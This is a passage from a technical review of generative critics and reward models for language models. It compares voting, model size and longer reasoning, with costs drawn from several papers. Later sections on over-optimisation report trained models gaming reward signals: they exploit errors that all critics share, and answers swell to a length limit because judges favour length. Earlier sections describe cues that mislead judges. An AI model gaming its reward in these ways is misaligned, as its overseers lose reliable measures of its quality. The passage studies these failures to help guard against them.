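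Technical failures can also count as objections. *Viva La Vida* (2026) reports a proof-search system that required unanimous approval and treated a critic's technical error as a rejection. If 2% of critiques fail in this way, requiring unanimity over 64 critiques rejects 73% of sound proofs, the same share as invented faults did in the earlier calculation. Rerunning the failed critique avoids this. The system also stored critiques to guide later attempts, so mistaken critiques could mislead the proof writer. DeepSeekMath-V2 faces a similar risk when it revises proofs in response to reported faults, and Huang and colleagues saw correct solutions spoiled this way in their revision experiments.

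### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

*When Verification Fails* (2026) measured how often a critic rejects a wrong solution without finding the error, which the paper calls a lucky catch. On GPQA, the critic rejected 75 wrong solutions but identified the error in only 19. On AIME problems, it rejected 117 and identified the error in 30.

A rule that rejects a proof for any reported fault can correctly reject a wrong proof even when the critique's reason is invalid. If a check discards every critique with an invalid reason, some of these wrong proofs pass. The check still protects sound proofs and gives the proof writer better advice, but the critic must then produce enough critiques for at least one to find the real error.

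A critic can grade proofs with good accuracy without assessing the mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a crude rule for a set of 292 labelled proofs. It calls a proof correct if the problem does not contain the word "triangle" and the proof contains a line of three dashes, and wrong otherwise. The rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. It worked because language models often fail at geometry and the models that wrote the best proofs used dashes to separate sections. A critic that learns from grades alone can pick up the same cues.

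Their training experiment gives some support to this. Reinforcement learning on human verdicts raised a Qwen critic's precision, the share of the proofs it accepted that were correct, from 23% to 54%. On problems with a numerical answer, which a program can verify, precision rose only from 60% to 63%, within the variation between runs. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the critic mostly learned to notice missing justifications and to apply a stricter standard.

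Two studies from 2026 examine cases where a judge makes the correct choice but gives an unsound critique. Both study pairwise judges, which would be right about half the time by guessing. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that 20% to 30% of correct choices come with flawed critiques. It gives 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge. On mathematics problems, by contrast, models very rarely reached a correct answer by invalid reasoning.

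The study rates a critique by its overlap with a human one, so a critique can count as flawed if it makes different but reasonable points or mentions only trivial weaknesses. The rates therefore probably overstate how often the reasons are false. They also do not apply to pointwise critics, although a critic can easily guess the right grade on a scale with only three grades too.

In the same study, models that had not been trained to check critiques often misjudged them. The researchers labelled 49 critiques as sound or unsound and asked three models to judge them directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 73%, GPT-5-mini on 49% and GPT-4o mini on 27%. When Gemini instead compared the main points of each critique with those of the human critique, it was right on 92%. The sample is small and the task is not mathematics, but the results suggest why Shao and colleagues trained their meta-verifier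 on expert grades instead of relying on a prompt.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, replace the single quality score with a list of points that a good critique should cover. A model learns from human critiques to write such a list for each pair of answers. Another model then marks each point as correctly covered (m points), missing (u) or misstated (e), and the quality of the critique is

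2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A critique that covers three points, omits one and misstates one scores 6/9 = 0.67. A misstatement adds twice as much to the denominator as an omission. The judge gets this bonus only if its choice is right, so a persuasive defence of the wrong answer earns no bonus. Of the 60,000 training pairs, 12,000 came with human critiques. Judges trained this way did better on all seven benchmarks than judges trained only on whether their choice was right.

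## More votes, more parameters or longer reasoning

Liu and colleagues conclude from their work on DeepSeek-GRM that running a critic many times can improve it more than building it on a larger model. On RewardBench, their critic with 27 billion parameters scores 86.0% with one greedy critique and 88.5% with a vote over 32 critiques. It scores 89.8% with eight critiques when a filter keeps only the better four. A version with 671 billion parameters scores 88.4% with one greedy critique. But the two critics also differ in training, and the smaller one needs far more compute to match the larger one's score.

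### The 27B critic against the 671B critic

The 0.1-point difference between 88.5% and 88.4% is a tie. A RewardBench score is the average accuracy over four categories, and with 2,985 items each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points. If the two critics' verdicts differ on a tenth of the items, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points. The filtered result's 1.4-point lead is two standard errors, so it is probably real.

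The filter may account for more of that lead than the votes do. The eight filtered critiques score 2.8 points higher than the 671B critic on the harder chat items and 2.9 points higher on reasoning, but gain almost nothing elsewhere. Scalar reward models, such as the filter, do well on the harder chat and reasoning items.

Training is a more serious confound. For lack of resources, Liu and colleagues gave the critics above 27B no reinforcement learning and fine-tuned them on only 50,000 example critiques, against 186,000 for the 27B critic. They also tested the 27B critic before its reinforcement learning, which allows a fairer comparison:

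| Critic | Training | Greedy | 8 votes | 32 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B | Example critiques | 84.5% | 85.3% | – |
| 27B | Example critiques, then reinforcement learning | 86.0% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| 236B | Example critiques (50,000) | 85.3% | – | – |
| 671B | Example critiques (50,000) | 88.4% | – | – |

With the same type of training, the 671B critic scores 3.9 points higher than the smaller critic, and voting over eight critiques closes only 0.8 points of that gap. Reinforcement learning raises the smaller critic's greedy score by 1.5 points and doubles its gain from eight votes. The smaller critic therefore needs both reinforcement learning and voting to catch up.

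The larger critics could also have been improved with reinforcement learning and voting. If reinforcement learning had also added 1.5 points to the 671B critic's score, it would have reached 89.9% with a single critique, level with the score from eight filtered critiques. Voting over several of its critiques might have raised the score further.

More total parameters don't always make a critic much better. The 236B critic scores only 0.8 points higher than the 27B critic with similar training, and 4.7 points lower on the harder chat items (72.5% against 77.2%). The 236B critic's base model, DeepSeek-V2.5, is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 21 billion parameters per token, fewer than the 27B critic. The 671B critic is built on the later DeepSeek-V3, so its lead over the 236B critic reflects better pretraining as well as size.

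Voting helps DeepSeek-GRM more on RewardBench than on any of the other three benchmarks, and Liu and colleagues did not test the larger critics on those three.

### Compute, memory and waiting time

DeepSeek-V3 holds 671 billion parameters in memory but uses only 37 billion for each token, while Gemma-2-27B uses all of its 27 billion. If critiques are equally long, 32 votes from the 27B critic take about 23 times as much compute as one critique from the 671B critic (32 × 27 = 864, against 37). Eight votes take about six times as much, and the smaller critic uses less compute only with a single vote. If the larger critic were a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, eight votes from the smaller one would take about a third of its compute.

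This calculation counts only the tokens that the critics write. Before writing, a model reads the prompt and stores intermediate results for each of its tokens, and critiques that start from the same prompt can share those results. DeepSeek-GRM shuffles the answers between votes, which limits the sharing. Two answers have only two possible orders, however, so the critic needs to read the prompt twice at most, however many votes it casts. With a prompt of 1,500 tokens and critiques of 500 tokens, k votes require

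2 × 1,500 + 500k

tokens, compared with 2,000k without sharing. A critic that sees one answer at a time has no order to shuffle and reads the prompt only once.

The table compares the options, taking one critique from the 671B critic as 1 unit of compute. For the filtered results, the second model reads the same prompts and every critique:

| Method | RewardBench | Compute, critiques only | Compute, with shared prompt | Parameters in memory |
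|---|---|---|---|---|
| 671B, one critique | 88.4% | 1 | 1 | 671 billion |
| 27B, one critique | 86.0% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 27 billion |
| 27B, 8 votes | 87.7% | 5.8 | 2.6 | 27 billion |
| 27B, 32 votes | 88.5% | 23 | 6.9 | 27 billion |
| 27B, 8 critiques, best 4 counted | 89.8% | 12 | 5.1 | 54 billion |

Sharing makes votes look much better when the prompt is long and the critique is short. But even under these assumptions, matching the 671B critic with plain votes takes seven times its compute. The filter scores higher than 32 plain votes and uses less compute, but it doubles the memory.

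The smaller critic needs about 25 times less memory for its parameters at the same precision. At two bytes per parameter, its parameters take up 54 gigabytes and fit on one 80-gigabyte GPU. The 671B critic's parameters take up 671 gigabytes even at one byte each, which requires at least nine such GPUs. Both critics also need memory for the intermediate results of the prompts and critiques in progress.

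Adding votes increases compute more than it increases response time. A GPU must fetch the model's parameters from memory to produce each token, and one fetch can serve several critiques. Eight parallel votes therefore take only a little longer than one, though the result has to wait for the longest critique. The filter adds a short delay because it cannot finish before the critiques do. On a fully loaded server, this advantage disappears because the extra votes take capacity from other requests.

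### Three sizes of one critic

*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test of votes against parameters, because it compares critics of three sizes, all trained on the same data and all used with voting. The critics are process reward models, which judge each step of a solution instead of the whole. For each step, the critic writes an analysis and a short program to check the mathematics, then uses the program's output to judge whether the step is correct. As in GenRM, the score is the average probability of "Yes", and a step passes if its score is at least 0.5.

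The training labels come from sampling. For each step, a language model completes the solution many times from before the step and many times from after it. A step is labeled bad if the share of completions that reach the right answer after it, divided by the share before it, is below 0.8. For example, if the share falls from 60% to 30%, the ratio is 0.5 and the step is labeled bad. A larger model, QwQ-32B, wrote the example critiques, and Zhao and colleagues kept a solution only if QwQ-32B's verdicts agreed with these labels on every step. This left 23,000 examples, about half of the original number.

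The test is ProcessBench, which asks for the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, or a statement that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on faulty solutions and on sound ones. Averaged over four sets of problems, the scores were:

| Critic | One sampled critique | 8 votes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenPRM, 1.5B | 57.3 | 63.4 | +6.1 |
| GenPRM, 7B | 75.2 | 80.5 | +5.3 |
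| GenPRM, 32B | 77.6 | 82.6 | +5.0 |

Eight votes from the 7B critic score 2.9 points higher than one critique from the 32B critic, using 1.75 times the compute. Eight votes from the 1.5B critic score 11.8 points lower than one critique from the 7B critic, using 1.7 times the compute. The results differ because increasing the critic's size from 1.5B to 7B adds 17.9 points, while increasing it from 7B to 32B adds only 2.4.

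Four votes might be enough for the 7B critic to match the 32B one. Under the variance formula, four votes remove 75% of the sampling variance and eight remove 87.5%, so most of the gain should come from the first four. Four votes would take 28 units of compute, compared with 32 for the larger critic, so the 7B critic would use less compute and less memory. Zhao and colleagues report results only for one and eight votes, so this is an estimate.

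Votes and parameters also seem to correct different errors. Moving from 7B to 32B adds 2.4 points with one critique and 2.1 with eight votes, and moving from 1.5B to 7B adds 17.9 and 17.1. The gap between sizes barely changes when every critic has eight votes, but it would shrink if voting corrected the same errors as added parameters.

Voting helps more on difficult problems. The 7B critic gains 2.3 points on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and 7.0 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. The 1.5B critic loses 1.5 points from voting on GSM8K, which can happen when a critic is wrong more often than right on some items. All these gains are measured against a single critique sampled at temperature 0.6. A greedy critique might have scored higher, as it did for DeepSeek-GRM, which would make the gains smaller.

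In the best-known result from *GenPRM*, the 7B critic with eight votes beats Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model ten times its size, by 80.5 to 78.3. This comparison shows little about the effect of voting, since the larger model is a classifier that gives only scores and was trained on different data. The 7B version of that classifier scores 73.5, so ten times the parameters added 4.8 points, about as much as eight votes added to GenPRM-7B. However, a critic that writes critiques and runs programs uses far more tokens than a classifier, so the two improvements require different amounts of compute.

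Writing one critique improved the score more than adding further critiques did. Zhao and colleagues trained another 7B model on the same steps to answer "Yes" or "No" directly, and it scored 60.0. One written critique added 15.2 points, and seven more added another 5.3.

### What a larger critic can change

Adding more votes does not change the error they share, but a larger model may get a fact or calculation right that the smaller one cannot, which changes its average score.

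In the earlier example, the shared error had a standard deviation of B = 1.0 and the sampling error one of E = 1.5. Suppose a larger critic has B = 0.6 and the same E. The typical errors are then:

| Votes | Smaller critic (B = 1.0) | Larger critic (B = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Eight votes from the smaller critic (1.13) easily beat one from the larger critic (1.62), so a comparison like the one on RewardBench would favour the smaller critic. But four votes from the larger critic are better than any number from the smaller one. A comparison that gives only the smaller critic several votes mixes up the two kinds of error.

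*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models as judges, having them choose between two answers on 50,013 pairs from 17 sources. Among the three Qwen3.5 models, agreement with the reference labels rose from 63.8% at 4B parameters to 66.7% at 9B and 70.8% at 27B, a gain of seven points with almost seven times the parameters.

Some of the shared error may come from how a judge weighs the different qualities of an answer. In the same study, the judges also compared the answers on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity and correctness, and Cao and colleagues estimated how much weight each quality carried in a judge's overall choice. A judge's weights were nearly the same in both halves of the data, with a reliability of at least 0.91, but the average correlation between different judges was only 0.61. A judge that gives too much weight to detail will probably do so in every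 vote, although the study did not test repeated votes.

Labelled examples can correct some of these priorities without a larger model. Cao and colleagues kept the judgements of the 87 qualities and fitted new weights to the reference labels. With 256 labels from each source, agreement for the 9B judge rose from 66.7% to 70.8%, equal to the unadapted 27B judge. The method still takes a lot of compute, because the judge assesses each quality separately in both orders, which requires 174 calls per pair. Ordinary fine-tuning on all the training labels doesn't need these separate calls, and it narrowed the gap between the 4B and 27B judges from 7.0 points to 2.7.

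Larger judges may also be harder to mislead. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of answers with human preferences and added irrelevant cues that favour the worse answer, such as greater length, invented authorities or a claim that most people prefer it. Correct choices then became wrong 22.2% of the time for Qwen3-8B and 26.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, against 11.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 12.4% for Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters.

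Some of these changes are probably random, since a judge with unstable verdicts will sometimes change them without any cue. Subtracting the changes from wrong to correct gives a better estimate of the cues' effect. By this measure, the cues lowered accuracy by about 10 points for both small Qwen judges, 5 for DeepSeek-R1 and 2 for Kimi K2. Voting could average out the random changes. It could also cancel a preference for the first answer if the order varies, but a preference for longer answers would remain. Length cues overturned 41.2% of Qwen3-8B's correct choices and 13.0% of Kimi K2's.

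These models differ in family and training as well as size, and training alone can have a large effect. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters, had a rate of 11.4% over the nine kinds of cue that apply to it, about the same as DeepSeek-R1's. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to its large, carefully selected preference dataset.

Larger models don't always judge better either. On PPE Correctness, Liu and colleagues list Llama 3.1 70B at 59.2% and DeepSeek-V2.5 at 58.5%, both slightly below their 27B critic's 59.8%. Tripathi and colleagues found that larger models were no more resistant to assertive or flattering rewrites. Averaging a few different models can sometimes reduce the shared error instead. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that averaging three judges based on different models reduced the deviation from human ratings by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment.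 If the judges' errors had been fully independent, the reduction would have been about 42%.

### Longer reasoning in each critique

The compute for eight short critiques can also go into one critique that is eight times as long. The long critique can build on its own earlier steps. After testing 2, 3 and 5 as divisors of 91, it can go on to 7, while eight short critiques may all stop at 5. However, it can also carry an early mistake through to the end, and it takes about eight times as long to write as short critiques generated in parallel. Some methods make a critic reason for longer than it would by itself, which *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) describes as a way to increase the compute used by critics that check solutions step by step.

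Liu and colleagues tried DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 300 RewardBench items. It has the same number of parameters as their 671B critic:

| Category | DeepSeek-R1 | 671B critic | 27B critic, 32 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 97.1% | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| Harder chat | 73.7% | 82.9% | 81.8% |
| Safety | 73.3% | 88.3% | 90.0% |
| Reasoning | 95.6% | 86.6% | 86.9% |
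| Average | 84.9% | 88.4% | 88.5% |

The evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that long reasoning does not significantly improve a general-purpose reward model. With 300 items, the average has a standard error of about two points. DeepSeek-R1 was also not trained as a critic, while the other two models were trained on preference data that included safety and chat. Its low safety score may only reflect a different standard for judging refusals. On reasoning, it scored 8.7 points higher than the 27B critic with 32 votes, which reached only 91.0% even when its critiques were filtered.

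Subramanian provides a cleaner test, with the same models judging with and without reasoning. Without it, they gave only a verdict and a probability. The small model, Qwen3.5-4B, could use up to about 4,000 tokens of reasoning:

| Judge | JudgeBench | LLMBar | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, verdict only | 65.6% | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, with reasoning | 84.0% | 84.7% | 85.0% |
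| GPT-5.6, verdict only | 84.4% | 87.8% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1% | 89.6% | 87.8% |

With reasoning, the 4B model roughly matches GPT-5.6 without reasoning. The 4B model gains as much from reasoning on LLMBar's instruction-following items as on JudgeBench's harder correctness questions. Reasoning helps GPT-5.6 much less on LLMBar, where its verdicts without reasoning were already right 88% of the time.

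These judges saw the competing answers together, but in one of Subramanian's tests, GPT-5.6 scored each of 16 answers separately, on a scale of 1 to 100. Subramanian then checked whether the highest-scoring answer was correct. Reasoning raised the success rate from 74.4% to 91.2% on 180 prompts, at a cost of about eight cents per prompt.

Subramanian compares reasoning with no reasoning, whereas the baseline for extra votes already includes a written critique, so the two gains are not directly comparable. Subramanian ran each test once, and the small reasoning model received the answers in only one order. The test had to intervene to control the length of the model's reasoning for 26% to 63% of its verdicts. The model took a median of 117 seconds per judgement on a shared laptop GPU.

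Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that longer reasoning had almost no effect on accuracy. Ten models judged 600 answers to very difficult exam questions, once with low and once with medium reasoning effort. Their average accuracy was 96.5%, with an average difference of 0.1 points between the two effort levels. Vaugrante and Hagendorff therefore recommend low effort, along with short prompts and cheaper models.

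That advice applies to a much easier task than most critics face, because the judges received the correct answer with every question and only had to compare two results. The labels also made differences hard to detect. If at least 90% of the judge designs agreed on an item, their majority verdict became its label, which settled 553 of the 600 items. People labelled the other 47. On those, effort changed 13.5% of the verdicts but changed accuracy by only 0.3 points.

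The two studies are compatible if reasoning helps mainly by working out the correct answer. Subramanian's results support this. When 14 decision models, which do not reason in writing, received a reference answer written by GPT-5.6, eleven scored 90.3% to 93.4% on JudgeBench, compared with 93.1% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning. On PPE Correctness, the correct answer also helped DeepSeek-GRM far more than votes did.

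Long reasoning and votes can work together, as in Heimdall, where votes still removed more than half of the errors that remained after training.

### Which option costs less

If a developer pays by compute, k votes from a smaller critic are cheaper than one critique from a larger one only as long as

k × (active parameters of the smaller critic) < active parameters of the larger critic,

assuming equally long critiques and ignoring the prompt. For GenPRM, this allows four votes at 7B for each critique at 32B. For DeepSeek-GRM, it allows only one vote, since 27 billion and 37 billion are so close. Votes therefore compete best against larger dense models and worst against mixture-of-experts models.

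A developer who rents the hardware also pays for idle memory. The 671B critic occupies nine GPUs even if it receives one request an hour, while the 27B critic occupies one. If both use their GPUs equally well, the 27B critic with eight votes is cheaper until it needs more than nine GPUs. At that point the larger critic could do the same work with between a sixth and two-fifths of the compute, depending on how much of the prompt the votes share. Voting is therefore a good choice for small workloads and for developers whose hardware cannot hold a larger model. If an outside provider charges by the token, the developer does not pay separately for idle memory, and the choice depends on the price per token.

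Testing the critic on labelled items can show which improvement is worth paying for. A few votes are enough when the critic's verdict varies but is usually right. If the critic makes the same mistake every time, a larger model, longer reasoning or a reference answer is a better use of the money. A reference answer is often the cheapest of these when many answers share one question.

A developer can also reserve the expensive judge for doubtful cases. Subramanian had a decision model judge every item and sent those it judged with low confidence to Claude Opus 5.5, a large Anthropic model, with reasoning. On LLMBar, sending 17% of the items to Opus gave 91.7% accuracy, the same as using Opus for all of them. On JudgeBench, even sending 60% gave only 92.3%, compared with 94.4% for Opus alone. Disagreement among a critic's votes could be used to identify doubtful items, but this would miss items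 on which all the votes are wrong in the same way.

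## Averaged scores as a training signal

When a critic chooses among finished answers, a wrong score affects only that choice. In reinforcement learning, the scores train the model, so an error also affects its later answers. Averaging the scores from several critiques makes the training less erratic, but the model can still learn to produce whatever all the critiques overrate.

### How noise enters an update

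As in the training of DeepSeek-GRM, GRPO computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Every score and the distances between scores therefore affect training, whereas best-of-N selection depends only on which answer scores highest.

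In this invented example, the critic would give four answers average scores of 8, 6, 5 and 4 over many critiques. One unlucky critique gives the best answer a 3:

| Answer | Long-run average | One vote | Advantage | Mean of 8 votes | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | −1.34 | 7.5 | +1.45 |
| B | 6 | 6 | +1.34 | 6 | +0.29 |
| C | 5 | 5 | +0.45 | 5 | −0.48 |
| D | 4 | 4 | −0.45 | 4 | −1.26 |

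With one vote, training pushes the model away from its best answer. The mistake also affects C, which gets a positive advantage even though its own score was right. With eight votes, A's scores of 3, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9 and 9 average 7.5, and the ranking is correct again.

Averaging helps less when the answers are equally good. Suppose every vote in a group is a 7, except that one of the eight votes for one answer is an 8. That answer's mean is 7.125, but its advantage is +1.73, the same as if its mean were 10, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. Leaving out the division avoids this. Single whole-number scores would often have tied here and caused no update.

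Some noise also cancels without extra votes, since each training step combines many answers and sampling errors are too high about as often as too low. A developer can therefore spend compute either on more critiques of each answer or on more answers. Let V be the variance of the critic's long-run average score between answers, E² the sampling variance of one vote, g the cost of generating an answer and training on it, and c the cost of a critique. Ignoring the division by the standard deviation, each answer adds noise roughly in proportion to V + E²/k and costs g + kc. A fixed budget then gives the steadiest update when (V + E²/k)(g + kc) is smallest, which happens at

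k = (E/√V) × √(g/c).

With the figures from the earlier example, E = 1.5 and V = 5 (4 from quality and 1 from the shared error). One vote is best if an answer takes as much compute as a critique, two are best if it takes ten times as much, and eight are best only if it takes about 140 times as much. Extra votes help more when the answers are close in quality. With V = 0.25 and equal compute for answers and critiques, three votes are best.

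### The cost of a training step

Suppose a training step uses 512 prompts with 16 answers each, and a strictly pointwise critic votes eight times on every answer. That makes

512 × 16 × 8 = 65,536 critiques per step.

Scoring 8,192 answers with eight votes each takes 65,536 critiques. At 500 tokens each, the critiques total 33 million tokens, while the answers, at 1,000 tokens each, total 8 million. If the critic has 27 billion parameters and the model in training has 8 billion, writing the critiques takes 13.5 times as much compute as writing the answers. With one vote per answer, it takes 1.7 times as much. A critic that reads all 16 answers to a prompt together needs only 4,096 critiques for eight votes, though each critique is much longer.

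Real runs are of a similar size. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports training a model on a critic's scores for 90 steps, with a batch size of 512 and eight answers per prompt. If the batch size counts prompts, the run produced 368,640 answers, and voting over eight critiques of each would have required about 2.9 million critiques.

Liu and colleagues write that this inefficiency hinders the large-scale use of critics like DeepSeek-GRM in online reinforcement learning, which they leave to future work. Running the votes in parallel saves less waiting time during this training, because tens of thousands of critiques can occupy all the available hardware.

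*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses the probability that a decision model assigns to an option as the reward, rather than a written critique. Computing this probability takes a single pass through the network. According to the paper, verifiers that reason in writing are more accurate, but they produce long outputs.

### What developers disclose

DeepSeek has gone furthest in replacing scalar models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on its V4 models, the company no longer uses scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, a generative reward model judges the answers using rubrics (lists of grading criteria). The network that writes the answers also serves as the critic, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles. DeepSeek describes the scores as highly robust and says the method needs few human annotations. The report's description of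 the critic includes no measurements to support these claims, and it does not specify the number of votes or whether the critic sees one answer at a time.

Using one network as both writer and critic saves the memory a separate critic would need, but both roles then have the same gaps in knowledge. A model that doesn't try dividing 91 by 7 when it answers may not try it when it grades either. The critic also affects the released model indirectly, because reinforcement learning trains specialist models for different fields, and the final model learns from the outputs of more than ten of them.

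*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which describes a later model, reports no new training algorithms and attributes essentially all of the improvement to larger, more varied and more verifiable sets of tasks and environments. The quality of a critic that judges without reference solutions matters less when the tasks include them.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes NVIDIA's critic, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. It reads two answers, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, scores each for helpfulness, and then gives a score that ranks them. It is therefore pointwise only in the looser sense. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same kind of critic on every pair of answers to a prompt and aggregates the scores. With 16 answers per prompt, as in Nemotron 3 Nano's reinforcement learning, each answer would get 15 helpfulness scores, in effect a vote with a different rival answer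 each time. NVIDIA also adjusts the rewards to encourage shorter answers of the same quality.

The online retailer Shopee uses a smaller critic, with 8 billion parameters. According to *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), the critic compares each new answer with a reference answer when one exists. The reward is 1 if the new answer is at least as good and 0 if it is worse. This needs only one comparison per answer, but if every answer in a group beats the reference, they all get the same reward and provide no training signal for GRPO.

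None of these descriptions shows a strictly pointwise critic voting several times on each answer. Most published gains from such voting are on benchmarks and in answer selection, so its value in large training runs remains uncertain.

### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2022 that a model's reward can keep rising in training while its quality, measured by a separate standard, falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. Averaging several reward models was an early defence. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) summarises the studies of 2023 and 2024. They found that such ensembles often reduced over-optimisation, especially if their members already differed before they were fine-tuned as reward models, but that the model being trained could still exploit mistakes all members shared.

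Afrin and Shihab explain why the judges' scores cannot expose these mistakes. If u is the part of the error that is specific to one of J judges, their expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the scores around their mean, is

(J − 1)/J × Var(u),

which does not contain the error they share. As in Shin and Sala's proof, separating that error from quality takes outside evidence, and the same holds for repeated votes from one critic.

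Selecting the highest score makes the remaining error worse. If the error in the mean score has variance v, Afrin and Shihab show under mild assumptions that the winner among K answers is overrated on average by at most √(2v ln K), apart from any constant offset. The table gives the expected overrating in a simple case, with equally good answers, independent normal errors and the earlier figures of B = 1.0 for the shared error and E = 1.5 for the sampling error:

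| Votes | Best of 16 answers | Best of 1,024 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 points | 5.9 points |
| 8 | 2.0 points | 3.7 points |
| Unlimited | 1.8 points | 3.2 points |

With eight votes, the best of 1,024 answers is more overrated than the best of 16 with a single vote.

In training, unlike in a single search, the critic writes new critiques at every step, so the model can't learn to obtain a score that was high by chance. It can learn to satisfy a preference that recurs in every critique, such as one for long answers. Extra votes may even help it do this by making the reward for length more consistent. Training also produces answers unlike those the critic was tested on. Afrin and Shihab's guarantees cover searches that react to earlier scores only if the errors stay within the same limits on the new answers, and training may well break that condition.

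Answers can exploit critics that write critiques, just as they can exploit scalar reward models.

### Training with judges that reason

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) measured over-optimisation with judges that reason in writing. They trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to choose the better of two stories, either directly or after reasoning. Each judge then helped train a story-writing model through online DPO, in which the model writes two stories, the judge picks one, and training makes the chosen story more likely relative to the other. A separate judge with 32 billion parameters compared stories from different stages of training, and Raychev and colleagues converted its verdicts into Elo ratings.

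On a fixed set of human-written stories, reasoning judges of every size agreed with the 32B judge more often than non-reasoning judges did. Yet in seven of eight matched pairs of runs, the writer reached a higher peak rating when trained with the non-reasoning judge. In one run with a 4B reasoning judge and a 4B writer, the writer's rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the writer at its peak would win about 85% of comparisons with the final version. Across the eight pairs, ratings fell from peak to end by an average of 130 points with reasoning judges and 60 with non-reasoning judges.

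These results do not show that reasoning makes a judge easier to exploit, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning, and the others by imitating correct verdicts. The 32B judge also gives verdicts without reasoning, so it may share preferences with the other judges that don't reason. When Raychev and colleagues had another model compare the best stories from two of the pairs, it preferred those from the judge without reasoning in only 42 of 80 cases. The fall from 803 to 501 is harder to dismiss, because the 4B judge had learned its preferences from the 32B judge's labels.

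Majority votes over five or 16 judgements made the reasoning judges modestly more accurate. To save compute, Raychev and colleagues used only one judgement for each order of the stories during training, so they did not test whether votes delay the fall. When they trained a 4B writer, replacing the 4B non-reasoning judge with a 14B one raised the peak from 1,488 to 1,719, on a scale shared by all the runs. Among reasoning judges, the 8B one did slightly better than the 14B one.

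A critic's benchmark accuracy may not predict whether a model trained on its rewards will collapse. *R-Align* (2026) describes two critics, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores on three benchmarks differed by at most 0.6 points. Each supplied the rewards for training the same 8B model. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but the model trained with RRM-32B collapsed on tests of general ability, science, programming and instruction following.

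*Nemotron 3 Nano* cites earlier work for the view that generative reward models generalise better than scalar ones and so reduce the risk of reward hacking. These two studies show that the risk remains, but they do not contradict that view, since neither repeated the same training with a scalar reward model.

### Averaging two judges during training

*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) used the average of two models' ratings to train a 4B model on medical questions with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The judges rated answers against a rubric without writing critiques. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the trained model scored 0.296 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the only judge and 0.338 with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the only judge. It scored 0.307 with the average of both, so adding the weaker judge lowered the score.

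Liu, Harrington and colleagues got a better result by using the judges' disagreement. They replaced an answer's reward with the group's average, which makes the answer's advantage zero, if its two ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale's range. This excluded about 5% of the answers and raised the score to 0.347. A version that also gave more weight to confident judges reached 0.364 with DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o mini as the judges. But GPT-4o mini also graded the test, which could favour a model trained on its ratings.

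A developer could apply the same rule to repeated votes by one critic, though it would miss any error that all the votes share.

Several judges shared the error of favoring long answers. On a subset of HealthBench, training with GPT-OSS-120B as judge raised the share of answers that reached a 4,000-character limit from 4% to 97%. The trained model scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266, though the limit cut off its answers and probably lowered its score. With GPT-4o mini as judge, a length penalty halved the average length of answers and raised the score from 0.296 to 0.314. Once a developer has identified a shared error, a penalty like this can correct it.

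### Training a critic on its own agreement

*ConsistRM* uses votes to train the critic itself, which is pairwise. For each pair of answers, the critic writes eight critiques, each with a verdict of +1 for one answer or −1 for the other. The method adds the mean of these verdicts to the mean of the labels it gave the same pair in earlier rounds, and the sign of the total becomes the new label. A verdict receives a reward of +1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. If the total is zero, the pair receives no reward. Matching critiques that are closest in meaning to the rest receive another 0.1.

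With Qwen3-8B, ConsistRM raised the average over five benchmarks from 70.9% to 73.5%. Training on human labels reached 72.5%, and using a simple majority vote as the label reached 71.7%. Without the memory of earlier labels, ConsistRM's average fell to 70.4%. The researchers used labels to remove every training pair that the critic judged correctly in all eight attempts, though the paper describes the method as free of human labels.

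The paper reports that the trained 4B critic kept improving as the number of votes rose to 16, and eventually matched an 8B model, although one might expect training for agreement to make further votes useless.

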